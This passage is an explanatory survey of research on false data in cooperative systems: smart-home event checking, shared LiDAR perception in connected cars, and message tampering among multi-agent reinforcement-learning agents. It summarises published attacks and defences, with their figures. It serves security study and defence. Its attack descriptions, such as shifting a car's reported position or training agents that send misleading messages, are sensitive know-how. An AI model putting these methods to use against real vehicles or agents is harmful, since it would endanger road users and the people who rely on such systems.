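$$\text{RMI} = \frac{H(E) - H(E \mid F)}{H(E)},$$

where $H(E)$ is the uncertainty about whether the event is happening and $H(E \mid F)$ is the uncertainty that remains after taking the measurement into account. A value of 100 percent means that the measurement settles the question. Peeves ignores measurements that score 40 percent or less. For the closing door, sound level scored 100 percent and vibration 99 percent. Some useful sensors were unexpected. An air-pressure sensor inside the fridge reacted when the office door closed, and power meters throughout the room registered a voltage spike when someone switched the ceiling light.

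Peeves then combines the useful measurements into a score for each reported event and rejects the event if the score is too low. The table shows the effect of a lenient and a strict limit on some of the 22 event types.

| Event | Real events in the test | False events caught if no real event may be rejected | Real events rejected if 99.9 percent of false events must be caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| Door opened | 179 | 100 percent | 0 |
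| Fridge opened | 28 | 100 percent | 0 |
| Light on | 25 | 99.98 percent | 0 |
| Window opened | 24 | 0.35 percent | 1 |
| Window closed | 24 | 17.63 percent | 8 |
| Doorbell used | 27 | 0.36 percent | 15 |
| Radiator off | 21 | 7.65 percent | 21 |

For nine types of event, Peeves made no errors in the test. For 15 types, it caught about 99.9 percent or more of false events without rejecting a real one. It failed completely with the radiator, which changes little in the room at the moment it switches off.

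The poor result for opening the window was due to one real opening, which scored so low that accepting it would have meant accepting almost everything. Rejecting it made it possible to catch 99.9 percent of the false openings. The researchers think such cases arise when someone does something unusual, such as opening the window only an inch.

Several of the perfect results also need some caution because they rest on few events. There were no false alarms in 28 fridge openings, but the actual false-alarm rate could still be as high as about 10 percent. For the door, with 179 openings, the corresponding limit is below 2 percent.

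An attacker who can read the sensors could wait to send a false event until it would look real. Birnbach and colleagues tested this attack on Peeves, set to catch 99 percent of false events sent at random times. By choosing the best moments, the attacker got a false "fridge closed" event accepted 56 percent of the time, typically after waiting about eight minutes. For "door opened", the same method raised the success rate to only 2 percent. Most events leave their traces in the sensor readings afterwards, so by the time the attacker sees a good opportunity, it has usually passed.

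Peeves can also expose faults. During the experiment, a window shade confirmed commands but was stuck, and a radiator valve kept heating because a pin was blocked.

### When the checking sensors are hijacked too

Peeves is designed on the assumption that the sensors it uses for checking haven't been hijacked. This is risky in a home where all the devices may be cheap and poorly protected. Peeves takes a weighted sum of the sensors' measurements, so a hijacked sensor could send a value extreme enough to outweigh all the others, as the false 602 did in the drones' average.

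A follow-up study, *Haunted house* (2022), confirmed that a system is vulnerable to hijacked sensors if it relies on a single classifier, the program that judges whether an event is real. It proposed a more secure design based on sensor fusion. For example, if each sensor's data led to a separate verdict, one hijacked sensor could change only one verdict, though several hijacked sensors could still outvote the rest. For 11 types of event, the study also detected most suppressed events without false alarms.

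Ozmen and colleagues found a weakness that attackers can exploit without hijacking any sensors. Suppose a television and a lamp both brighten the room. When someone turns on the television, an attacker falsely reports that the lamp has come on, and the light sensor's reading appears to confirm it. If a rule unlocks the patio door when the lamp comes on, the door unlocks. Events with opposite effects can help an attacker suppress a report. For example, if an air conditioner cancels out an oven's heat, an attacker can suppress the report that the oven is on without the temperature revealing it.

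A test of Peeves and another system, HAWatcher, used a studio flat and a patient room with 16 sensors in total. An attacker could evade the checks for 67 percent of the physical patterns that Peeves had learned and 75 percent of those that HAWatcher had learned. The original Peeves office had three times as many sensors in one room, so fewer events there would have looked alike, but the results from the flat and patient room are probably closer to how the systems would perform in an ordinary home.

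Software rules that combine information from several events stopped 40 percent of the attacks on Peeves and 64 percent of those on HAWatcher. After the researchers moved two sensors in each place so that every event left a distinct pattern, none of the remaining attacks worked.

A camera can check many kinds of event at once. *Seeing Is Believing*, by Fu, Du and colleagues, describes IoTSentry, a system that compares two pictures of a device taken a short time apart to detect whether its state has changed. If a door sensor reports that the door has opened but the door looks the same in both pictures, the system raises an alarm. In a week of tests at two sites with 21 devices, it caught 99.24 percent of false events at one site and 97.23 percent at the other, with no more than two false alarms a day at each. Two a day is probably too many for a household, since people soon ignore alarms that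 are usually wrong.

IoTSentry also assumes that the camera has not been hijacked. Cameras have been among the main targets of botnets since Mirai, so if a home relies on one camera to check everything else, that camera should be particularly well protected.

### Has anyone used false events in a real crime?

There may be no publicly documented case of a criminal using false events from one household device to set off another. Birnbach and colleagues support their warning with laboratory demonstrations and faults in their own office, and cite no real burglary. By contrast, the US court documents attribute more than 300,000 attack commands to the four botnets.

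The difference probably has more to do with money than with technical difficulty. A botnet's operator can sell access to millions of devices to other criminals, some of whom extort payments from victims. A burglar who wants to use a false event has to know one household's rules and be there when the door unlocks, and breaking a window is usually easier. However, a burglary that relies on a false event could go unnoticed, because the log would show an ordinary "door opened" followed by an ordinary unlocking.

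### What manufacturers can prevent

The EU's Cyber Resilience Act and the UK's product security law both regulate manufacturers of connected products. Manufacturers are the right place to start, because an attacker must take over a device before using it to send floods of traffic, infect other devices or report false events. Unique passwords and years of updates would reduce all three. Separate update keys or public-key signatures mainly limit infection, since they prevent one compromised unit from endangering others of the same model.

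Rules for new products do little about devices already in people's homes, and the attacks on flaws from 2007 suggest that some of these devices will remain in use for a long time. Securing a lamp or door sensor also doesn't give the hub a way to check the device's reports if someone takes it over anyway. That check has to be part of the hub or the owner's rules. Without buying more sensors, an owner can require a second, independent sign that someone is home, such as a code entered at the door, before the hub unlocks anything.

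## Connected cars that share what they see

Connected cars can combine their sensor data to detect the objects around them, which engineers call collaborative perception. A car has its own cameras and laser scanner, so it can check much more of the data it receives than a smart-home hub that has to rely on a door sensor. But other cars' data is most useful for areas the car's own sensors can't see, such as behind a parked lorry, and there the car can't check it.

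The usual attacker here is an insider who controls a car with a valid identity, so authentication doesn't help.

### Points, features and boxes

Most research systems use LiDAR, a scanner that measures distances with laser pulses. It typically makes ten scans, or frames, a second, and each one produces a cloud of points. A neural network turns the points into a feature map, a grid of numbers that describes what the network has found at each place, and then into boxes around the detected objects. Cars can share the points, the feature map or the boxes.

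| Method | What the cars send | What a false message contains | Main trade-off |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early fusion | Raw LiDAR points | Points on the surface of a car that isn't there | Keeps the most detail but sends the most data |
| Intermediate fusion | Feature maps | Altered numbers at some places in the grid | Sends less data and keeps much of the detail |
| Late fusion | Boxes around detected objects | A box in an empty place, or in the wrong place | Sends the least data but loses detail |

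An altered feature map is harder to recognise than a false box or a suspicious cluster of points, because its numbers have no obvious meaning to an engineer. Most research on attacks concerns intermediate fusion, which is also the most common method in research systems.

### Altered features and the number of honest cars

In *Adversarial Attacks On Multi-Agent Communication*, Tu, Wang and colleagues (2021) tested what happens when one car slightly alters its feature map. They took LiDAR recordings from self-driving cars and simulated what other cars in the same scene would have recorded. The attacker knew the receiver's neural network and searched for the small changes that would cause the most detection errors. Random changes of the same size had no effect.

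The table shows the receiver's average precision, a score out of 100 that falls when the receiver misses real objects or detects false ones. The last column gives the scores for a version of the network that takes the median of the other cars' features instead of the mean.

| Cars, including the attacker | No attack | One attacker | One attacker, median |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 82.2 | 7.6 | 12.8 |
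| 4 | 89.9 | 52.3 | 67.7 |
| 6 | 92.9 | 76.2 | 86.3 |

Adding honest cars weakens the attack because each message has less influence on the result. In the example of drones that average their positions, a larger group helped less because the attacker could send a more extreme value. Here the researchers limited how far each number could change, assuming that the attacker wants to stay unnoticed. The benefit of extra cars therefore depends on attackers keeping to such a limit or receivers enforcing it.

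Additional attackers cancel the benefit. In a group of four cars, the score fell to 28.3 with two attackers who planned their changes together, and to 12.1 with three.

Using the median reduces accuracy when nobody attacks, from 92.9 to 90.8 for six cars. Training the network on altered messages worked better. It raised the two-car score under attack from 7.6 to 83.4, slightly above the original network's score without an attack. However, a network trained against one attacker scored only 75.3 against three, compared with 88.5 for a network trained against three.

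Such training also depends on knowing the attacker's method. In *Among Us*, Li, Fang and colleagues (2023) trained a network against one way of calculating the changes. It scored 75.6 against that method but only 43.2 against a different one.

An attacker who doesn't know the receiver's network does much less damage. In the two-car tests, the strongest such attack reduced the score from 82.2 to about 72. But if all cars use the same network, anyone who owns one of the cars can study that network.

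### Inserting and removing objects

Tu and colleagues' attack caused as many errors as possible, which makes it easy to notice. In *On Data Fabrication in Collaborative Vehicular Perception*, Zhang, Jin and colleagues (2023) repeated it and counted an average of 56 false objects per frame, many of them off the road or facing the wrong way. They designed attacks that insert or remove a single object at a chosen place, and tested each one in 300 simulated traffic scenes.

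| Method | Successful insertions | Successful removals |
|---|---|---|
| Early fusion | 86.0 percent | 87.3 percent |
| Intermediate fusion | 90.0 percent | 99.3 percent |
| Late fusion | 98.7 percent | 0.3 percent |

With late fusion, the attacker can insert a fake car by sending one extra box, but can't delete the boxes that honest cars send, so a real object stays visible as long as one honest car reports it. With the other two methods, the network detects objects after combining the data, so the attacker's points or features can hide an object that honest cars have also recorded.

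The insertion rates are somewhat generous because the researchers counted an insertion as successful if a detected box overlapped the intended place at all. Some of the false cars may therefore have appeared partly in the wrong place.

The team also recorded eight scenarios with three real cars at MCity, the University of Michigan's test site, and applied the attacks to the recordings. The data came from real sensors and roads, but no car was attacked while driving. In one scenario, a car was turning right at a green light when the attacker inserted a false vehicle that seemed about to cross its path. With early fusion, the false vehicle appeared in 76 percent of frames, and Baidu's Apollo driving software stopped the car to let the false vehicle pass. With intermediate fusion, the attacker could place an obstacle directly in front of the car in 92 percent of frames.

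In another scenario, a parked car was about to join the road while a vehicle approached from behind. The attacker removed that vehicle from the first 45 frames. It reappeared in the last five, too late for Apollo to react, and Apollo reported a collision.

### Comparing maps of free and occupied space

Zhang and colleagues also built a defence called CAD (Collaborative Anomaly Detection). Each car divides the road around it into free, occupied and unknown areas and sends this map to the others along with its sensor data. If one map shows an area as free and another shows it as occupied, at least one of the two cars is faulty or malicious. The receiver leaves disputed areas out of the merged map unless its own sensors show whether they are free or occupied.

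The receiver then compares the merged map with the objects that collaborative perception detected. A box in a free area suggests someone inserted an object, while an occupied area without a box suggests someone removed one. An attacker can send a false map too, but can't change the maps of honest cars.

This worked in both MCity scenarios. In the right-turn scenario, the false vehicle was in the victim's blind spot, but another car could see that the space was empty. In the other, where the victim was joining the road, CAD warned of the missing vehicle 2.1 seconds before the possible collision.

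In the simulated scenes, CAD caught between 81 and 84 percent of the insertions and removals. The paper's abstract gives 91.5 percent, with fewer than 3 percent false alarms. The lower figures come from the more detailed results and are probably more reliable.

CAD needs at least one honest car that can see the place in question. The honest cars' maps covered 99.9 percent of the area within 10 metres of the victim and 95.6 percent within 30 metres, so an attacker using a blind spot usually has to place the false object further away. Zhang, Zhang and Mao (2026), in *From Stealthy Data Fabrication to Unsafe Driving*, examined an earlier attack that places false objects in blind spots. In a typical example, the nearest false object was more than 20 metres from the victim and often several lanes away, where it would rarely affect driving.

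### Sampling other cars until the results agree

Li and colleagues' defence, ROBOSAC, needs no maps. The receiving car first detects objects using only its own data. It then picks a few other cars at random, runs the detection again with their data added, and compares the two results. If they differ too much, it assumes that the group included an attacker and picks again. If no group passes within a set number of tries, the car relies on its own sensors.

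If a share $\eta$ of the other cars are attackers and the receiver wants data from $s$ cars, a random group contains no attacker with a probability of about $(1-\eta)^s$. To find such a group with probability $p$, the receiver needs at most

$$N = \frac{\ln(1-p)}{\ln\bigl(1-(1-\eta)^s\bigr)}$$

tries, rounded up. With one attacker among five other cars, groups of three and a probability of 99 percent, $N$ is 7. The formula is slightly optimistic for so few cars. Only four of the ten possible groups of three leave out the attacker, so seven tries succeed about 97 percent of the time. Seven tries took roughly 200 milliseconds on a powerful graphics card, which is just fast enough for a LiDAR that scans five times a second but too slow for one that scans ten times.

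In a simulated intersection with six cars, the receiver scored 63.5 when it used only its own data and 39.7 when it used everyone's data, including the attacker's. Sharing without a defence was worse than not sharing. The ROBOSAC defence raised the score to 77.3.

Honest cars are most useful when they report something the receiver has missed, but these reports also make the shared result differ from the one based on the receiver's own data. ROBOSAC therefore has to tolerate some disagreement, which a careful attacker could exploit. In 2023, Li and colleagues warned that future attackers might find dangerous changes that caused only a small difference in the result, although the researchers knew of no such attack at the time.

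### Moving a real car by half a metre

In 2026, Zhang, Zhang and Mao developed an attack that leaves the number of objects unchanged but makes a real car appear slightly to one side of its true position. In any one frame, the false position is at most half a metre from the true one. The attacker can make a car in the next lane seem to move into the victim's lane, so that the victim brakes unnecessarily. The opposite shift can make an obstacle seem out of the way, so that the victim brakes too late.

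An error of half a metre matters because it affects where a self-driving car expects other objects to go. A tracking program estimates each object's movement from its positions in successive frames, and a prediction program extends that movement into the future. Suppose a car in the next lane is driving straight ahead, and the attacker makes it appear 0.17, 0.33 and 0.5 metres closer to the victim's lane in three successive frames, a tenth of a second apart. A tracker that used these positions without adjusting them would calculate a sideways speed of 1.7 metres per second. The car's predicted position two seconds later would then be 3.8 metres to the side of its real one, which is about the width of a lane.

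In general, if the error grows steadily to $\epsilon$ over $k$ frames that are $\Delta t$ apart, the predicted position after a further time $T$ is wrong by

$$\epsilon\left(1 + \frac{T}{k\,\Delta t}\right).$$

A check on a single frame can detect only $\epsilon$. In the example, the rest of the formula multiplies it by almost eight. Real trackers smooth the positions, so they react less sharply. In the researchers' tests, shifts of half a metre per frame led to a tracking error of about 1.4 metres, which the prediction program turned into an average error of about 3 to 5 metres.

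The researchers then ran closed-loop simulations, in which the victim's reactions to what it detects change what happens next. False movement into the lane made the victim brake on a clear road in 9 of 12 runs. Its speed fell by an average of 52 percent within a second. When the attacker made a stopped car appear to be outside the lane, the victim braked late in 4 of 10 runs. In the worst run, it was still travelling at 22 kilometres per hour a tenth of a second before the collision.

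With so few runs, the true rate of false braking could be anywhere from about 43 to 95 percent. The attack was also much weaker on data from real cars. It brought the predicted distance between the two cars below 3 metres, close enough to trigger emergency braking, in only 7 to 11 percent of cases on recordings from real roads, compared with 19 to 50 percent on simulated recordings. The attacker also needs a suitable car close to the victim, although 85 percent of the simulated scenes the researchers considered had one.

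### Why the older checks miss it

CAD ignores small conflicts between its maps because measurements from uncompromised cars never match perfectly. In Zhang, Zhang and Mao's tests, it raised an alarm only if the conflict covered more than about 2.7 square metres. Inserting a car 4 metres long and 2 metres wide into empty space creates a conflict of 8 square metres, but shifting the same car half a metre sideways creates one of only 2 square metres.

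A defence called LUCIA compares feature maps instead and gives less weight to cars whose maps differ a lot from the others'. The shift alters between 50 and 400 of the roughly 140,000 places in a feature map, so the change almost disappears when averaged over the entire map. The attacker's trust score fell only from 0.509 to 0.494, so the attacker kept nearly all of its influence.

The researchers set each defence to raise a false alarm in 5 percent of normal cases, a rate at which random guessing would also catch 5 percent of attacks. In tests on sequences of frames, CAD caught between 5 and 13 percent, while LUCIA and another feature-based defence, MADE, caught between 4 and 9 percent. ROBOSAC caught no more than 5 percent in tests on single frames.

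Brief attacks are hard for these defences to detect, even when the attacks don't rely on small shifts. *Don't Let One Lie Survive A Hundred Truths* (2026) tested attacks that lasted five frames or a few more. In one five-frame test with a single target object, LUCIA had a detection rate of 24.5 percent and a false-alarm rate of 28.0 percent, so its alarms did not help identify attacks. ROBOSAC rarely raised an alarm, whether or not there was an attack.

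### Checking one object at a time

Zhang, Zhang and Mao's own defence, PoseGuard, first selects the objects that matter for the next driving decision, which are those that might come close to the car's planned path. For each one, it compares the position from the combined data with the position from the car's own sensors. If the two disagree, it compares the different cars' features in the small area around that object, where a change that was hard to detect among 140,000 places is much easier to see.

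PoseGuard detected 58 to 84 percent of the attacks on simulated recordings and all 22 in the closed-loop runs. On real recordings it detected only 49 to 53 percent, though that was far more than the other defences detected.

PoseGuard works because the attacker has to compete with honest cars that report the object's true position. To win, the attacker usually has to send unusually strong features, which PoseGuard detects. When the researchers left the features at normal strength, PoseGuard caught only 9 to 15 percent of the attacks, but the attacks also moved the object to the intended position less often.

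The 5 percent false alarm rate could be a bigger problem than it sounds, because at ten frames a second it would mean a false alarm every two seconds for each object that PoseGuard checked continuously. False alarms should be less frequent in practice because PoseGuard makes the final comparison only for objects where the combined data doesn't match the data from the car's own sensors. A driving program would still need a way to respond to an alarm, which the researchers leave to future work.

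A car could respond to this attack by trusting its own sensors, since the shifted car is close by and usually in plain view. Zhang, Zhang and Mao mention this option, but say that nobody has yet found a reliable way to ignore other cars' data when it isn't needed and still detect hidden objects.

### When an honest car looks like the attacker

All the defences that compare cars' reports assume that a car whose reports conflict with the others' is probably sending false data. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Trust Poisoning in Vehicular Collaborative Perception*, showed how an attacker can use this assumption against an honest car. The attacker puts a specially shaped object on or beside the road, which LiDAR detects from some directions but not from others, and doesn't need to send messages or hijack anything. One design uses parallel panels that let laser pulses through from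 one side and reflect them from another.

An honest car that can't see an obstacle from its position reports nothing there, while the others report the obstacle. The defence wrongly flags the first car as hiding something and reduces its influence or excludes it. The group then loses that car's other observations, perhaps including a pedestrian that no other car has detected.

In tests with four defences, including CAD and LUCIA, the attack made the defence suspect the targeted honest car in up to 87.76 percent of scenes. Detection accuracy fell by up to 6 percentage points. The attacker needs to know the detection network and the defence to design the object, but not to use it. The researchers built full-size prototypes and confirmed with a real LiDAR that the prototypes behaved as intended, but they measured the effect on the group's decisions in simulated tests and on recorded data.

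The sensor networks that discard extreme readings have a similar weakness, since they also reject correct readings from a thermometer next to a fire. A more sensitive defence makes this worse, because one that reacts to a half-metre shift will also react more often to honest cars that see the same object differently.

Liu and colleagues suggest that each car test its own data and mark the places where the data is uncertain. The other cars then ignore those places when judging how far to trust that car. This reduced the attack's success rate by 35 to 100 percent, depending on the test. But an attacker could presumably mark the place of a false object as uncertain too, so the remedy may weaken the defence against ordinary false reports.

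### One car with many certificates

Defences that count or compare senders also depend on each sender being a different car. In a Sybil attack, one attacker poses as many members to outvote the honest ones. A measure that protects drivers' privacy exposes connected cars to this attack.

A certificate from a trusted authority confirms that a car's signing key belongs to a legitimate vehicle. If a car always used the same certificate, anyone with receivers along the road could follow its journeys. Designers therefore give each car several certificates that don't identify it, and the car switches between them. If several are valid at the same time, an attacker who controls the car's software can use them together to appear as several cars, each sending messages with genuine signatures.

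If four honest cars and one attacker with 16 usable certificates surround a car that runs ROBOSAC, the receiver counts 20 senders. Only four of the 1,140 possible groups of three contain no false sender, so seven tries have about a 2 percent chance of finding one. If they fail, the receiver falls back on its own sensors. The attacker has then deprived it of the honest cars' help without making it accept a false object. In Li and colleagues' tests, the score was 77.3 with such help and 63.5 without it.

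An attacker with many identities could also weaken CAD by disputing the honest cars' maps until little remained except the victim's own. Zhang and colleagues calculated that with the victim's map alone, CAD still found 70 to 72 percent of false objects with early and intermediate fusion, compared with about 80 percent normally. For missing objects, the rate fell from about 40 percent to between 24 and 29 percent. These rates include ordinary detection errors as well as attacks.

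Combining features by their median protects the receiver only while most senders are honest, so enough false identities would defeat it. Extra identities seem to help an attacker less with the half-metre shift. When Zhang, Zhang and Mao had two attackers target the same car, its false position became more accurate, but a third attacker added little.

Each false identity has to claim a position, which the receiver can check with its own sensors. If 16 senders claim to be cars within view, the receiver's LiDAR should detect cars at those positions. An attacker can claim positions in blind spots, but an ordinary road has a limited number of them. The receiver could also notice that all the messages arrive from the same direction. Neither check requires anyone to reveal which certificates belong together.

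In another approach, misbehaviour reporting, a car that receives implausible data sends it as evidence to a central authority, which can link the suspicious certificates to one vehicle and revoke them all. This limits how long an attacker can continue, but it can't stop an attack that takes effect within three frames. The authority would also have to weigh the evidence carefully, because Liu and colleagues' object could lead several honest cars to report another honest car.

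Privacy also makes it harder to judge a sender by its past. *Zero-Query Transferable Pretend Benign Attacks with Amortized Online Generation for Cooperative Perception* (2026) proposes a defence that looks for sudden changes over time and considers each identity's history. When a car changes its certificate, its history presumably restarts unless the receiver can tell it is the same car. An attacker could use this to discard a bad reputation, and honest cars would also lose the good reputations they had built up.

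### From road trials to ordinary traffic

Simple messages giving a car's position and speed are much closer to everyday use than shared LiDAR data. The standards body SAE published a standard for sharing sensor data between vehicles in 2022, and Zhang and colleagues reported in 2023 that companies had begun road trials of collaborative perception in Germany, France, the United States and Japan. In 2026, Zhang, Zhang and Mao still tested academic open-source software, and noted that commercial systems may have defences their makers don't disclose. Collaborative perception between ordinary cars therefore still seems mainly confined to trials and research. None of these studies reports an attack on public roads.

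The first widely used systems may well share detected boxes, because these need the least data and cars with different neural networks can all use them. Anyone with a valid certificate could then easily insert a false car, but would have difficulty removing a real one that an honest car could see, so false braking would be the more immediate danger.

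## Learned messages between AI agents, compared with attacks on a single model

Connected cars share data mainly to detect objects, and separate software then decides how to drive. In other cooperative systems, each agent has a single neural network that takes in the other agents' messages and chooses its next action. Researchers train these agents by reinforcement learning, in which the agents try actions and a program adjusts their networks to increase a numerical reward. The agents can also learn what to send each other, in which case their messages are lists of numbers whose meaning no engineer chose.

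Altering one of these messages changes the input to a trained model, as an adversarial example does. But the attacker can make different kinds of changes, and an agent with several teammates has defences that a model working alone may lack.

### Small changes everywhere or any change in a few messages

Engineers call the rule by which an agent chooses its actions a policy. For agent $i$ in a group of $N$, it has the form

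$$a_i = \pi_i(\tau_i, m_1, \ldots, m_{N-1}),$$

where $a_i$ is the action, $\tau_i$ is the agent's own history (what it has observed and done so far) and the $m$'s are the messages from the other agents. Sun and colleagues assume that an attacker picks one victim and alters up to $C$ of the messages it receives at each step, with

$$C < \frac{N-1}{2}.$$

The altered messages may contain anything. The victim's own observations stay correct, but it doesn't know which messages are false. In a group of ten, each agent receives nine messages, so the attacker can control at most four.

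An adversarial example against a single model follows a different rule. Li, Guo and colleagues (2023), in *Attacking Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning by Adversarial Minority Influence*, give the usual definition for an image $x$ with the correct label $y$. The attacker looks for an altered image $x_{\text{adv}}$ such that

$$F(x_{\text{adv}}) \ne y \quad\text{and}\quad \lVert x - x_{\text{adv}} \rVert \le \epsilon,$$

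where $F$ is the model and $\epsilon$ is a small limit on the total change. The attacker can alter every pixel, but only slightly.

| | Adversarial example against one model | False messages to a cooperating agent |
|---|---|---|
| Size of the change | Small, but possibly in every part of the input | Any size, but only in a few messages |
| Access | The victim's own input | A link to the victim, or its least protected teammate |
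| Reach of the harm | One wrong output | Possibly later decisions and other agents too |
| Spare inputs | Usually none | Other senders may have the same information |

In one of Sun and colleagues' tasks, the network takes in 157 numbers, of which 93 describe the agent's own situation and 64 come from eight teammates' messages. An attacker who controls two of the messages can set 16 numbers to any value in the permitted range but can't change the other 141. Defences designed for small changes don't cover this kind of attack. They also fail for text, because replacing one word can reverse a sentence's meaning and greatly change its numerical form while the sentence still looks normal.

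An attacker without access to the victim can use a poorly protected teammate instead. That teammate can mislead the others even without sending messages. Li and colleagues trained a hostile agent to move in ways that led the other agents into bad decisions, although it couldn't alter their observations and had no information about their networks. They claim the first successful attack of this kind on real robot swarms. Checking messages would not stop it, but Sun and colleagues point out that an agent behaving oddly does its own job badly and is therefore easier to notice.

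Whether harm spreads from a misled agent to the others depends on the task. In Sun and colleagues' two main tasks, one agent's actions don't affect another's results, so these experiments can't show spread. Spread is easier to see in a simulated hunt where at least two predators must attack the same prey at the same time. If a false message sends one of them elsewhere, its partner fails too. In the drone swarm with one misled member, a false position made a neighbour crash.

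Errors also accumulate over time. If a defence picks a safe action 99 percent of the time, the chance of 200 safe actions in a row is about 13 percent. The same applies to a single agent that makes many decisions, so the contrast in the table is strongest for a model that only classifies one image.

The other contrasts are also partly a matter of degree, because messages are model inputs like any others. Sun and colleagues compare their attack to one on images, in which the attacker changes a few pixels by any amount. Their defence resembles one that classifies an image from random subsets of its pixels. The image defence works because neighbouring pixels contain overlapping information, so even a single image has some redundant inputs.

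The clearest remaining difference is that an agent receives messages from several machines. An attacker who controls a camera's image can change a hundred pixels as easily as one, but an attacker who falsifies messages may have to break into another machine for each additional message. The defences that follow depend on this added difficulty.

### Acting on many small subsets of messages

Sun and colleagues call their defence Ablated Message Ensemble, or AME. The agent trains without an attacker and sees only $k$ randomly chosen messages at each step, so it learns to act on partial information. In use, it runs the same network once for every possible subset of $k$ messages, and each run produces a candidate action. If the actions are separate options, such as moving north or staying put, the agent takes the most common candidate. If they are quantities, such as a speed, it takes the median.

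Suppose there are ten agents, and the attacker controls two of the nine messages that one of them receives. The number of possible pairs is

$$\binom{9}{2} = 36, \qquad\text{of which}\qquad \binom{7}{2} = 21$$

contain only honest messages. The 21 clean pairs are a majority, so the median can't leave the range of their suggestions. If they all suggest speeds between 40 and 50 miles per hour and the 15 contaminated pairs suggest 200, the agent still drives at 50 or less.

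With subsets of three, only 35 of the 84 are clean. The other 49 can all suggest 200, and the median is then 200 as well. In general, the guarantee for the median requires

$$\binom{N-1-C}{k} > \frac{1}{2}\binom{N-1}{k}.$$

The table shows how many subsets are clean in a group of ten. The guarantee holds where the number is more than half.

| Altered messages | Subsets of 1 (9 in all) | Subsets of 2 (36) | Subsets of 3 (84) | Subsets of 4 (126) |
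|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8 | 28 | 56 | 70 |
| 2 | 7 | 21 | 35 | 35 |
| 3 | 6 | 15 | 20 | 15 |
| 4 | 5 | 10 | 10 | 5 |

Against three or four altered messages, the agent has to consider one message at a time. This loses a lot of information, because the agent can never combine what two teammates have seen. Sun and colleagues advise using the largest $k$ that meets the condition for the expected number of attackers, which is two in this example.

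When the agent chooses among separate options, the guarantee depends on how well the honest messages agree. The winning action must get more votes than there are contaminated pairs, which means at least 16 of the 36, so that at least one clean pair must have suggested it. The agent can check the vote count at every step, but there is no guarantee in advance that any action will get 16 votes.

Like W-MSR in sensor networks, the median keeps the result within the range of the honest values. When those values are actions, the range can include a dangerous one. Suppose a car has to pass a tree, and 11 clean pairs produce the action of steering left while 10 produce steering right. If the 15 contaminated pairs produce driving straight ahead, the median of the 36 actions is also straight ahead, and the car hits the tree. Sun and colleagues acknowledge that an action within the range may be unsafe,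 but expect this only in extreme cases.

They also calculate how much reward an attacker can cost the agent. For separate options, the total reward can't fall below the worst result the agent could have had without an attack when acting on one random subset at each step, provided the conditions hold throughout. For quantities, the expected reward can fall by at most

$$\frac{\epsilon_R + \gamma V_{\max}\,\epsilon_P}{1-\gamma}.$$

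Here $\epsilon_R$ is the largest difference in immediate reward between two actions in the honest range, and $\epsilon_P$ measures how much their consequences can differ. $V_{\max}$ is the largest possible total reward, positive or negative, and $\gamma$ is a number just below 1 that makes later rewards count for less.

This limit can be very loose. If $\gamma$ is 0.99 and two actions in the range lead to different outcomes only 1 percent of the time, then $\epsilon_P$ is 0.02. The formula then allows a loss of 1.98 times $V_{\max}$, almost the full gap between the best and worst possible results. The experiments are therefore a better guide than the formula to how well the defence protects quantities.

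### What happened when attackers altered the messages

In Sun and colleagues' first task, nine simulated agents look for food on a flat field, and each can eat only food of its own colour. An agent loses half a point for every step until it has eaten all its food, and one point each time it touches poison. Agents can sense only a short distance, so one that sees a teammate's food sends that teammate the location.

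In the second task, ten distributors stock three products for 300 buyers. Each distributor sees only its own customers' orders, so it reports them to the others to help everyone estimate overall demand. A distributor loses points if its stock doesn't match its orders.

The simplest attackers sent random values or rearranged the reported demand, for example by swapping the most and least popular products. The strongest used reinforcement learning themselves and were rewarded whenever the victim lost reward. In both tasks, AME used subsets of two, which for quantities guarantees protection against two altered messages.

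Agents without a defence lost much of their reward. Under the learned attacks, they sometimes did worse than agents that had never received messages. The same happened to the simulated cars that shared data without a defence.

With one or two altered messages, agents that used AME earned about as much reward as without an attack. The guarantee doesn't cover three altered messages, but these agents still did better than undefended ones. This is plausible because the guarantee allows for an attacker who can make every contaminated subset lead to the same harmful action, and a real attacker may not manage that.

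Sun and colleagues also tried adversarial training, which means training the agent while an attacker alters its messages, but it didn't help. Training on altered messages did work well in Tu and colleagues' tests on connected cars, where the attacker could make only small changes. Sun and colleagues suspect that their agents had too much to learn, because the changes to their messages were large and could appear in any of them.

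The messages in the first two tasks followed a fixed format. A third task tested learned messages by having nine agents identify a handwritten digit together. The image measures 28 by 28 pixels, and each agent sees a 5-by-5 patch. The agents move around the image for five steps and exchange lists of 32 numbers that they have learned to produce. Learned attacks again misled the undefended agents, and AME again made them much more robust. Against random messages, AME worked well even when six of the eight messages were altered. Random messages presumably do less damage than coordinated ones because they don't push the agent in a common direction.

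AME needs more computation than an undefended agent, but not necessarily 36 times as much. In the food task, even an agent that used one random pair of messages at each step did much better under attack than one that used all the messages. When two of eight messages are altered, a random pair contains neither of them 54 percent of the time, while the undefended agent always uses both.

The same idea can help find the attacker. In another test, the researchers compared the action each message suggested by itself with the median suggestion. Over 20 episodes with two hijacked and six honest teammates, the hijacked teammates' suggestions were further from the median. An agent that can exclude a false message this way can safely use larger subsets. In a group of 30 with three attackers, excluding one attacker's message raises the largest safe subset from five messages to eight. However, an honest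 teammate with unusual information would also stand out.

### Attackers and filters that adapt to each other

Jan Blumenkamp and Amanda Prorok studied harmful messages between trained agents in 2020. Sun and colleagues report that the pair showed self-interested agents in a cooperative game could communicate in ways that harmed all the other agents. In *Mis-spoke or mis-lead* (2022), Xue, Qiu and colleagues instead describe the work as a study of random noise in competitive games, and criticise it for offering no defence except retraining the agents.

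Xue and colleagues studied how much damage an attacker could do by learning which messages to send. They took over one agent in a trained team and let it keep acting normally while a second network altered its messages. Training rewarded this network when the team did badly and penalized it for changing the messages too much.

One test used the hunt, with three predators and six prey on a 7 by 7 grid. At first the attacker's changes were almost random and had no obvious effect. As the attacker learned, the team's score fell by 40 percent. In a harder version that penalised failed attempts to catch prey, it fell by 33 percent. The researchers stopped training the attacker when the score reached a set level, so a longer attack might have done more damage.

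In a traffic simulation, one attacker reduced the success rate from 99.9 to 87.2 percent with up to 5 cars and from 94.9 to 88.8 percent with up to 20. The uncertainty in the larger simulation was about 7 percentage points, more than the measured drop, so the results fit the idea that a single false message matters less in a larger group but don't establish it.

Their defence is a filter with two parts, a detector that estimates which messages are false and a reconstructor that tries to restore the original content. It brought the predators' score back close to its normal level. When the researchers kept the filter fixed and retrained the attacker against it, the score fell by about 30 percent in the easier hunt and 20 percent in the harder one. A defence that works against an attacker may therefore fail once the attacker adapts to it.

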